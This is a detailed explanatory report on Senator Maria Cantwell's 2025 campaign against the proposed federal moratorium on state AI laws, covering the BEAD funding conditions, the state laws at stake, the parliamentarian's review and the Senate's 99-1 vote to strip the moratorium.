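# Maria Cantwell's fight against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

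## What was the moratorium, and which state laws would it have stopped?

In May and June 2025, Republicans in the US Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own artificial intelligence laws, for ten years in most versions of the plan. They put the ban, soon known as the AI moratorium, into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that carried much of President Trump's domestic agenda. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, became one of the moratorium's chief opponents. She was the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which she had chaired until Republicans took the Senate majority in January 2025. Her successor as chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, championed the Senate's version of the moratorium. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from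 the bill, through an amendment that Cantwell led with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

### Why a ban on state laws ended up in a broadband program

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law with an ordinary bill, but ending Senate debate on one usually takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills on spending and revenue, avoids the 60-vote requirement. Debate on a reconciliation bill is limited to 20 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2025), so no vote is needed to end it and a simple majority can pass the bill.

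But everything in the bill has to concern the budget. Under the Byrd Rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous". If the presiding officer agrees, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill survives. Waiving the objection takes 60 votes. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan Senate official, advises on which provisions comply with the rule.

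The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) describes six tests, two of which posed a problem for the moratorium. A provision fails if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. A flat ban on enforcing state AI laws seems likely to fail both tests. However, a change in the "terms and conditions" of federal spending can satisfy the first test, and eligibility criteria typically do. A ban might therefore pass if it were written as a condition on a grant rather than as an order to the states.

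Cruz chose the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, which Congress created in 2021 to give states $42.45 billion for high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. The change brought broadband money into the argument about AI, and a committee aide told reporters that the Byrd Rule had prompted it, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*.

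### The text, from May 11 to June 25

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the first, simpler version of the moratorium on May 11. The committee advanced it early on May 14, after an amendment to remove it failed, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. The vote was 29 to 24 along party lines, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. On May 22, the House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214.

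The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the clause, printed it in full in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The clause would have barred any state or "political subdivision" of a state, including cities and counties, from enforcing for ten years any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could not have opted out. The House clause included $500 million to modernize the federal government's own computer systems.

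The moratorium would have let states keep enforcing laws that cleared the way for AI and, to some extent, generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other technology or conduct. Shortly before the floor vote, the drafters added an exception for provisions that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the exception followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help with enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

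Cruz's committee published its own text on June 5, which the Transparency Coalition reproduced in *In Congress* (2025). The text wrote the ten-year ban into the BEAD statute in almost the same words and added $500 million to the program, which states could also spend on AI infrastructure. A state that kept enforcing its AI laws could receive no further BEAD commitments, and NTIA could withdraw money it had already committed.

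As this draft was worded, a state that refused the money would still have been under the ban. The sentence containing the ban applied to every "eligible entity", the BEAD statute's term for a state or territory that can take part, and didn't mention whether the state had accepted any money. The funding penalty was in a separate subsection. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, read the draft this way, while Cruz's side presented the ban as a condition that a state could avoid by turning down the money.

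The June 5 text also lacked the House's exception for criminal penalties.

By June 23 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had approved a revised provision, and Axios (2025) reported that its drafters now called the moratorium a "temporary pause". Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, described her approval as a surprise. Cruz released the new text on June 25. The pause would still last ten years, but the ban itself covered only states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law, so the text now linked taking money to giving up enforcement. Of the new $500 million, NTIA would use $25 million to negotiate bulk contracts for AI infrastructure.

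Cruz's summary of the program, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states" because a state that took none of the new $500 million would not have to pause its AI laws. Cantwell answered the same day, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), that the text still held all $42 billion of BEAD funding "hostage". Much of that dispute depends on what "this section" refers to in the text.

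### How much the definition covered

The drafters kept the same definition of an automated decision system through all these changes. It covered any "computational process" that reduces its results to something like a score or a recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making". The process could use AI or machine learning, but "statistical modeling" or "data analytics" was enough.

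Very little in that definition requires AI in the everyday sense. A credit score computed with a decades-old regression formula fits, and so does a points system for ranking job applicants if its points came from statistics. Steve Elkins, a Democratic state representative who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told IAPP that the methods used to profile consumers run on a continuum from regression to neural networks. "No judge or jury will ever be able to find that boundary," he said. Cantwell warned in a second staff memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, that the definition could block state oversight of insurance algorithms, autonomous vehicles and utility rate models. Axios (2025) reported that the civil rights lawyer David Brody went further and argued that it would also block state taxes on data centers and laws against robocall scams.

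Some of these examples are stronger than others. A state rule written for insurers' algorithms clearly fits the definition. A utility commission that reviews every proposed rate the same way, however the company set it, could plausibly claim to be applying a general law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, Cruz promised in broad terms that "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property, would continue as before.

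The wording of the exceptions made that promise less reliable. Both the House text and the June 5 text joined the conditions for escaping the ban with "and". On the most natural reading, a law was exempt only if its purpose was to clear the way for AI, it imposed no special requirements on AI, and it charged no unreasonable fee. An ordinary consumer protection statute would fail the first condition, because its purpose is not to speed up AI. The sponsors surely did not intend this, and such a statute arguably does not "regulate" AI at all. Still, a company sued by a state could have argued that the ban covered the statute. The compromise that Blackburn and Cruz negotiated at the end of June, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, changed the first "and" to "or", which suggests that someone had noticed the problem.

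### The state laws on Cantwell's list

*Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, a memo Cantwell's staff wrote after the June 5 text came out, gives examples of what the moratorium would have meant for laws in more than 20 states. Cantwell opposed the moratorium, but the memo is fairly careful and contains more hedges than her press releases.

**AI governance laws** regulate AI directly, and they were the moratorium's plainest targets. Colorado's 2024 act was the most ambitious. Starting February 1, 2026, it was to require companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Utah's act, in force since May 2024, required certain businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI. California had passed one law requiring developers to publish information about their training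 data and another, the AI Transparency Act, requiring companies to mark AI-generated content and offer a free-standing way to detect it. Cantwell's staff gave January 1, 2026 as the Transparency Act's start date; the compliance site AI Law Tracker now lists August 2, 2026.

The Colorado act never took effect. The state first delayed it to June 30, 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler recounts, and on May 14, 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It keeps disclosure and documentation duties and some consumer rights where automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado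 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Robert Rodriguez, Colorado's senate majority leader and a sponsor of the replacement law, said the original "was pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Supporters of the moratorium can take that as vindication, since they often cited Colorado as an example of overreach. But Colorado also corrected its own law before any company had to comply with it, without Congress forcing it to.

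The moratorium applied to cities as well as states, so it would have covered ordinances in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis against software that sets rents. Cantwell's staff argued that landlords had used such software to collude. They also said Colorado had a statewide ban, which looks like a mistake, because Governor Polis appears to have vetoed that bill in May 2025.

**Profiling rights in privacy laws.** Seventeen states, including Texas and Tennessee, let consumers opt out of profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict traits such as finances, health or reliability. Cantwell's staff expected the moratorium to block these laws' provisions on automated processing but leave the rest in force. Elkins agreed about the provisions in Minnesota's law, even though they never mention "artificial intelligence". Collin Walke, a lawyer and former Oklahoma legislator who had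 worked on privacy legislation there, did not expect the moratorium to cover existing privacy laws, and predicted "a big legal fight" if anyone tried to apply it to them. Based on the definition alone, Elkins has the better case, because profiling almost always produces a score or classification.

Under the House's exception for criminal penalties, prosecutors could still have charged people who spread AI-generated sexual images, but victims would have lost state laws that let them sue. Washington's law lets people sue if they are harmed by the disclosure of a fabricated intimate image. Cantwell's staff conceded that this law might survive if a court considered it "content-neutral". California's law required platforms to let people report sexually explicit deepfakes and to remove those that met the legal criteria.

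**Election deepfakes.** Since 2023, Washington has let candidates sue over doctored depictions of them that lack a disclosure. Arizona imposes a civil penalty for deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election. Neither remedy is criminal, so neither would have qualified for the moratorium's exception for criminal penalties.

**Government use of AI.** Maryland requires its agencies to assess the impact of high-risk AI and forbids them to buy systems that do not meet its standards. New Hampshire bars its agencies from using AI for real-time biometric surveillance in public without a warrant. The staff read the moratorium as letting states enforce rules about AI they developed themselves, but not about commercial AI they bought. If that is right, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing conditions on their own purchases, which is hard to connect with the complaint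 that states were regulating the whole country.

**Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act** extends a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity to their voice, whether real or simulated. Cantwell's staff listed such laws as "possibly" preempted, reasoning that they single out AI. That caution was appropriate, because a law that protects a voice against any imitation is arguably technology-neutral. Cruz's committee later insisted that its language preserved such rights, but this did not reassure Blackburn, whose Tennessee constituents include much of the country music business.

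Cantwell's staff also acknowledged that states could have kept passing AI laws, since the moratorium banned only enforcement, but they thought few legislatures would bother to pass laws that nobody could enforce. Their memo erred in Cruz's favor by treating the exception for criminal penalties as part of the moratorium in general, when only the House text had it. Under Cruz's June 5 text, a state criminal law specifically on AI deepfakes could have been challenged too.

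Counts of the state laws at stake vary. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, counted at least 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The moratorium would have covered existing laws as well as future ones, since its text banned enforcing "any law or regulation" during the ten-year period. The National Retail Federation, which supported the pause, described it this way, but some other supporters said existing laws were safe. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* claimed that the pause covered only laws "not yet implemented".

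### The case for a pause, and Cantwell's answer

Supporters worried most about the number of different state rules. By late June, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted more than 75 AI measures in 2025 alone, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Startups often cannot hire lawyers to track all of them, as large companies can. The US Chamber of Commerce made this argument in *ICYMI*, a collection of endorsements from the Senate Commerce Committee. In the same collection, the American Innovators Network, which speaks for startups, described firms trying to comply "on a paper-thin budget". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had served on the House's AI task force, said the moratorium was for small companies, not Big Tech.

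The concern is reasonable, though none of the endorsements includes an estimate of the cost. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, gave the most useful testimony on this point. He said that companies had found the patchwork of state privacy laws "manageable" because the states had settled on similar concepts. He doubted that AI laws would converge in the same way, and he was most worried about states writing separate rules for the most advanced models, which raise national security questions. That is a reason to preempt state rules for those models, but a much weaker reason to suspend Arizona's penalty for election deepfakes.

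Cruz mainly emphasized competition with China. In his summary, he warned that the United States risked "ceding its dominance" unless Congress acted quickly, and said that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country. His argument about China depends on state laws slowing AI development enough to matter against a rival that large, and he gave no evidence in the summary that they did.

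Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast". The Consumer Technology Association wanted to give Congress time to write one national framework. Obernolte said that states become attached to the laws they have passed and then resist a federal replacement, which he blamed for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before. If he is right, each additional year of state lawmaking makes a national standard harder to pass.

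Cantwell replied that the bill removed state rules without putting federal rules in their place. At a press conference with Blackburn and two state attorneys general, which her office wrote up in the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, she said Congress "should be fighting to protect consumers, not enabling AI theft or fraud". She also objected to using reconciliation, which she said "isn't really meant to carry public policy". Attorneys general of both parties, from 40 states, had written to congressional leaders on May 16 to oppose the House clause. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, who was at the press conference, said a ten-year moratorium would leave the public "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech".

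Her office overstated the point when it wrote that "federal protections don't exist yet". In May 2025 Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. But Congress was not offering a federal counterpart to most of the laws on her staff's list. The House and June 5 texts contain no duties for AI developers and no deadline for Congress to write any, and the ban would not have ended early if Congress had passed a national standard in the ban's second year. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who carried Texas's AI law through its legislature, thought Congress was "still quite a ways away" from protecting his constituents. The day before the House vote, Blackburn told a Senate hearing that Congress could not "call for a moratorium on these things" until it passed a federal law that preempted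 the states.

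## Could the bill have cost states broadband money they already had?

The bill could have cost a state broadband money it already had if the state took some of the new money and then enforced an AI law. Neither Cantwell nor Cruz described the June 25 text quite accurately. Cantwell said it tied all $42.45 billion of BEAD to the moratorium, whatever a state chose to do. Cruz said the moratorium came only with a new, optional $500 million, about 1.2% of that sum.

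### Where the money was in June 2025

By June 2025 NTIA had obligated, or legally committed, the whole $42.45 billion to states and territories, which had spent some of it on administration and workforce programs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). Before a state could build networks, NTIA had to approve its final plan, and the state had to commit money to subgrantees, the BEAD statute's term for the internet providers that would do the work. Cantwell's staff wrote that no state had yet committed any money to subgrantees.

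On June 6, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department lengthened the wait by issuing new BEAD rules that required states to update their maps, run another round of bidding and submit new plans by September 4. The department also revoked its approval of three states' plans. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Commerce Secretary Lutnick's "Reform" of BEAD Broadband Program*, Cantwell predicted a delay of "at least another year" and called the new rules and the moratorium a "one-two punch". Her estimate was about right for the slowest states. Hearn (2026), in *NTIA Roth's Celebrates Major Policy Victory*, reported that NTIA had approved every plan only by late August 2026.

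The money legally belonged to the states' programs, but NTIA still controlled when they could build anything with it, so each side could cite a fact in its favor.

### The June 25 text, subsection by subsection

The bill would have amended the BEAD statute itself, section 1702 of Title 47 of the US Code. The Center for American Progress quotes the main passages in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). Leaving aside a lesser condition about bulk contracts, there were four parts:

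- **Subsection (p), on new obligations.** Once the bill became law, nobody could obligate money "made available to carry out this section" for spending by a state, a locality or "any other subgrantee" that was not complying with the moratorium, "as applicable".
- **Subsection (q), the moratorium.** It applied to any state or locality that had BEAD money obligated to it on or after the day the bill became law.
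- **Subsection (g), on deobligation,** the withdrawal of a commitment. NTIA could already withdraw grants for poor performance or waste. The bill added a new ground, failure to comply with the moratorium.
- **The certification duty.** States would have had to certify in their initial, semiannual and final BEAD reports that they were complying.

In a statute, "this section" normally means the whole section, which here covers the entire BEAD program. Cantwell was therefore right that subsections (p) and (q) were not limited to the $500 million. But both applied only to money obligated after the bill became law, and NTIA had already obligated the $42.45 billion.

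Cruz's office relied on that timing. A spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast, in *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025), that "all BEAD funds have been obligated" and that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills cost, had confirmed that the provision applied only to the new money. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Budget Reconciliation Title Section-by-Section*, CBO estimated that the provision would increase spending by $500 million. That estimate doesn't settle much, because total spending might not change if NTIA took money from one state and gave it to another on new terms.

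Cantwell's staff replied that a state's contract with an internet provider is an obligation too. Under that reading, (p) would have frozen almost all of the $42.45 billion, because states had yet to sign those contracts. The Center for American Progress made the same argument and noted that the drafters had added the reference to subgrantees after the June 5 version.

This reading is possible because the provision was carelessly drafted, but the rest of the sentence weighs against it. Subsection (p) blocked money for a subgrantee "that is not in compliance", and an internet provider has no AI laws to enforce. Subsection (q) did not cover a state that had received no new obligation from NTIA, so it is hard to see how such a state could have been out of compliance.

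### What Utah stood to gain and lose

Cantwell's staff used Utah, which already had a law on disclosing generative AI, as their example. NTIA had obligated $317 million to the state. In the staff's account, Utah would have had to certify compliance with the moratorium even if it wanted none of the new money, and could not have paid its providers until it certified. NTIA could then have withdrawn the $317 million for noncompliance and offered it back on the condition that Utah accept the moratorium. If Utah had refused, the money could have gone only to states that had agreed to pause their AI laws.

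The staff did not estimate how much new money Utah might have received. If NTIA had divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the original $42.45 billion, Utah's share of about 0.75% would have been about $3.7 million, or $3.5 million if NTIA first set aside the $25 million for bulk contracts. Accepting the new money would have put Utah's original $317 million at risk, roughly 85 times the $3.7 million.

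A state that wanted to keep its AI laws would presumably have turned the money down on such bad terms, so whether Cantwell's warning holds for the whole country depends on how safely states could decline it.

### Would every state have had to certify?

Read literally, the bill could have cost states broadband money they already had, because the June 25 certification clause had no exception for states that declined the new money. Cantwell's staff and the Center for American Progress both read the clause this way.

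But the staff treated certifying compliance as a promise to stop enforcing AI laws, which it would not have been for a state that declined. The moratorium covered only states with new obligations. A state without any could have kept enforcing its AI laws and truthfully certified compliance, because (q) required nothing of it. The Center for American Progress recognized this but saw a different risk, that NTIA might reject the certification and block the state's spending, leaving the state to sue.

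In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, wrote that subsections (p) and (q) affected only states that accepted new obligations. They did not adopt Cantwell's claim about certification.

### Would taking the new money have put the old money at risk?

Bullock and Arnold agreed with Cantwell on this point. Subsection (g) let NTIA withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, and did not limit this to funds from the new appropriation. They concluded that the subsection "clearly and unambiguously" covered all $42.45 billion, and added that a state could have triggered the penalty unintentionally. The bill's definition was broad enough to include statistical scoring, so an insurance regulator might have enforced a rule on how companies score their customers without thinking of it as an AI law.

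Cruz's summary from the Senate Commerce Committee listed what a state would have to do in return for the new money but did not mention this penalty. By June 30 his office had effectively conceded the point, telling Broadband Breakfast that states could have BEAD funding rescinded only if they took the extra money (*Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025). Five days earlier, the office had given a much broader assurance that the provision applied only to the new $500 million.

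NTIA would not have had to withdraw anything, since (g) used the word "may". But leniency from NTIA might not have protected a state's AI laws. Bullock and Arnold thought that private parties could "probably" enforce the moratorium, because (q) was worded as a flat prohibition and did not leave enforcement to the Commerce Department. Citing the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, they noted that courts had let private parties sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act.

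Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, described two ways an AI company could use the moratorium against a state's AI law in court. A company that expected a state to sue it could ask a federal court to declare that the moratorium blocked the law, or it could wait for the lawsuit and use the moratorium as a defense. Either way, a court could have stopped a state that had accepted its few million dollars from enforcing its AI laws, even if NTIA never touched the state's broadband grant.

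### Could Lutnick have pulled in states that declined?

Bullock and Arnold thought the June 25 text could indirectly cost states broadband money they already had. NTIA could withdraw a state's earlier funding on one of the existing grounds, such as an "insufficient level of performance", which the head of NTIA defines in advance. If NTIA then obligated the money again, to the same state or another one, the new obligation would be subject to the moratorium. The condition in (p) depended on when NTIA obligated the money, so it could apply even to money Congress had appropriated in 2021.

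This supports part of Cantwell's Utah example. She was right that old money, once withdrawn, could have been awarded again with the moratorium attached. But in her staff's account, NTIA would withdraw Utah's money for violating a moratorium that, on the better reading, did not yet apply to Utah. NTIA would have needed another reason for the withdrawal, which Utah could have challenged in court.

The Center for American Progress thought a simpler tactic was more realistic. NTIA still had to approve every state's final plan, so it could insist that the moratorium now applied to all BEAD money and withhold approval until the state agreed. The bill's text didn't clearly authorize this, but a state that needed the money soon might have given in before a court ruled.

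All of this depends on what the officials in charge would have been willing to do, so Cantwell emphasized a post by Lutnick on X. On June 25, the same day Cruz's office called the program optional, Lutnick wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws" by creating a single national standard. Cantwell said the post "exposed the true intention" of the bill, according to MLex's *Lutnick's remarks show reconciliation bill's 'true intention' for AI* (2025). Democratic staff also pointed out to Axios that Arielle Roth, the nominee to run NTIA, used to work for Cruz.

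The post is decent evidence of what Lutnick wanted. An optional $500 million grant program could have ended all 50 states' laws only if every state joined, and Lutnick's department ran the program that could have pressured them to. The post is much weaker evidence of what the bill's text meant. The provision did not use the post's terms, and the post did not explain how the national standard would come about. Lutnick may have been repeating the sponsors' case for the original moratorium.

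### The parliamentarian's second look

The parliamentarian had first cleared the provision on June 21, CFO Dive reported, citing an announcement by Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee. People familiar with the review told Axios that the $25 million for bulk contracts had helped because it gave the provision its own budgetary effect.

The parliamentarian reopened the review within days. Cantwell said on June 26 that "last night they said they had to re-write it", according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*. A source told Axios that the problem was the one Cantwell had raised: the text did not make clear whether the moratorium was tied to the $42 billion or the $500 million. Cruz's spokesperson declined to discuss private consultations and accused Democrats of trying to "wishcast in public".

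On June 27 Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian would let the provision stay in the bill if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*. This was a substantial win for Cantwell. The parliamentarian would have had no reason to add that condition if the June 25 text had plainly done what Cruz said it did.

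The Senate released new text the same day. The Center for American Progress, one of the harshest critics of the earlier wording, said the new text addressed nearly every problem the group had found with BEAD funding. In the U.S. Senate's copy of the compromise amendment that Blackburn and Cruz negotiated over the following days, (p) and (q) cover only money from the new appropriation, and only states that have received some of it must certify compliance. NTIA could no longer attach the moratorium to old money by withdrawing that money and awarding it again.

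But the drafters left the penalty in (g) largely unchanged. If a state had taken any of the new money and then broken the moratorium, NTIA could still have withdrawn the state's "grant funds", old as well as new. Arnold and Bullock wrote that the problems with existing BEAD money and private lawsuits were still relevant to the bill as it stood on the afternoon of June 30.

This met the parliamentarian's condition if she was concerned only with which states had to pause their laws, but not if she meant that the old money had to be safe. The second reading seems more natural, because a state that stands to lose $317 million for breaking a rule is under a condition that applies to that money. Arnold and Bullock argue that the private lawsuits raised a separate Byrd Rule problem, because a third party's right to sue is not a term of a grant between the federal government and a state. The Senate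 removed the whole provision the next day, so neither issue had to be resolved.

On June 30, Cantwell made a new argument: states could not really decline the $500 million, because Lutnick could distribute it through BEAD's regular formula and refuse to approve any state's plan that left it out. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong". Her concern had some basis, since the amendment gave states no explicit right to refuse the new money and keep the old. But it also gave Lutnick no explicit power to make them take it, and this claim relied more on guesswork about how the department would behave than any of her others about BEAD.

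### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, less than six months after the Senate vote, Trump tried to use broadband money against state AI laws without new legislation by signing an executive order on national AI policy. Section 5(a) (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set conditions for the BEAD money that its new rules had saved. States with AI laws that the department identified as "onerous" were to be ineligible for "non-deployment funds", the money left over after paying for networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

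The order did not affect the money states needed to build their networks, so it was narrower than what Cantwell had warned about in June. But it still involved far more than $500 million. McGrail (2026) gives an estimate of $21 billion, about half of the program. The order also makes Cantwell's suspicions about the administration seem more justified than they did in June, when they rested largely on one post by Lutnick. The president had now ordered Lutnick's department to withhold BEAD money over state AI laws.

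The condition had a weaker legal basis than the moratorium would have had. McGrail argued that the BEAD statute, which never mentions AI, does not clearly allow NTIA to impose such a condition. Cruz's provision would have added AI to that statute, but the Senate removed the provision. Experts also saw possible legal problems, though states were not certain to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025).

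The 90 days ran out on March 11, 2026. At the end of June, about $20 billion was still on hold, and Roth, by then head of NTIA, promised lawmakers guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September, NTIA opened part of the money to a new round of grants for places that earlier rounds had missed (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). It also indicated that guidance on other uses was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

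Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that at the end of that month senators were pressing NTIA for answers and states still did not know how they could use all of their BEAD money. It is hard to tell how much of this delay came from the AI clause and how much from the broader question of what to do with the savings. Neenan (2026) reported in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* that by November 12 states had lists of the locations tentatively eligible for the new round and about three months to settle challenges to them.

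## How did the Senate come to vote 99-1?

The vote was so lopsided because Cruz had already given up on the moratorium. In the last week of June, the senators known to oppose it made up a bare majority at best, and only a few of them were Republicans. Cruz then persuaded Blackburn to accept a five-year compromise, but she backed out about a day later. He then suggested that the Senate remove the moratorium without a recorded vote.

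### Cantwell's search for Republican votes

Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats, so they needed Republican help to remove the moratorium. They first turned to Senate procedure. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Commerce Committee, promised in his office's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025) to raise a point of order if the Senate bill contained a moratorium. On June 11, Cantwell led a letter from the committee's Democrats asking for a markup, a session at which members debate, amend and vote on a text. A markup would have forced the committee's Republicans, including Blackburn, to take a public position. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* includes Cantwell's timeline of the campaign.

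Cantwell and Blackburn had worked together on AI and privacy bills before. Each brought her state's attorney general to their June 18 press conference, the Democrat Nick Brown from Washington and Skrmetti from Tennessee. Blackburn strongly supported the budget bill but said the moratorium was "not the type of thing that we put into reconciliation bills", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). Cantwell pointed out that even Marjorie Taylor Greene, a hard-right House Republican, wanted the language removed. Asked about Trump's position, Cantwell said the White House "probably does not even understand all the implications here".

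Some Republicans were working against the provision without Cantwell. Axios (2025) reported on June 9 that Josh Hawley of Missouri was planning to draft an amendment with Democrats to remove it. In late June The Texas Tribune listed Hawley, Blackburn, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the most ardent Republican opponents. Blackburn had sent Majority Leader John Thune a letter opposing the provision, which Hawley had also signed. Four Republicans and all 47 Democrats would have made a bare majority of 51, but the Tribune reported only that "most" Democrats appeared to agree.

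Cantwell's office kept publishing lists of the moratorium's opponents. The June 18 list included the AFL-CIO labor federation, 260 state lawmakers and the national associations of state insurance and securities regulators. On June 27 and 28 the office released more statements and letters, some under the heading "10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that rarely agrees with the Center for American Progress, was the most useful name for persuading Republicans. Cantwell told the Senate on June 29 that when those two are on the same side, "chances are you should be listening to what they have to say".

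Cantwell aimed that speech largely at Republicans. Her office excerpted it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans' Big Beautiful Bill*. She noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Cruz's state, had just signed a law on autonomous vehicles. She also read from a letter in which 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. The governors accepted that AI would dominate industrial competition with China, but wrote that the country should not give up its people's "health and safety and prosperity" to win. They added that states had led in acting against China, for example by banning Chinese-affiliated companies from owning farmland.

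Cantwell went further and argued that the moratorium would help China by stopping states from acting against Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The text supported her, since it protected AI systems "entered into interstate commerce" wherever their developers were based. But her point did not answer Cruz's argument that state laws would slow American companies down. The farmland bans are not AI laws, so the moratorium would not have affected them.

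Outside groups lobbied on both sides. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives of past warnings about AI, including some by Cruz. The American Innovators Network organized emails, calls and texts in favor of the moratorium.

### The five-year compromise

On the night of Cantwell's speech, Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz. Their amendment, number 2602, would have shortened the pause from ten years to five and added exemptions for the kinds of laws Blackburn cared about most. As section 2 described, it also would have limited the pause to states that took some of the new $500 million.

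The amendment, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), would have let states keep enforcing requirements on AI that came from a "generally applicable" law. It gave examples: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also listed "a body of common law", which is law that judges develop through their decisions. But the exemption was for laws that "may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI and automated decision systems.

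Blackburn said the new exemptions would let states protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins*. Cruz defended the deal similarly and later told the Senate that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed a moratorium the year before. He welcomed the compromise as a response to the growing patchwork of state laws.

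The critics concentrated on the burden test. If it applied to every example on the list, it could have undone the exemptions Blackburn had negotiated, because a law written in response to AI tends to burden AI more than anything else. The Institute for Law and AI thought that it did apply to every example. In a statement that Cantwell's side circulated in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, the institute pointed to the comma after "common law", which suggested that the words following it qualified the whole list. It concluded that Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the voice-protection law that Blackburn most wanted to save, would probably have failed the test. (Cantwell's own press release dropped that comma when it quoted the clause.)

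Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, disagreed. He argued that the broader exemption made the laws Blackburn wanted to protect more likely to survive, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. He was probably right compared with the earlier text, which did not name those kinds of law. But Blackburn had promised that states could keep protecting children and artists, and a better chance in court fell well short of that promise. Tennessee could still have argued that the ELVIS Act was technology-neutral, but it would have had to convince a judge.

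### An old robocall law under the burden test

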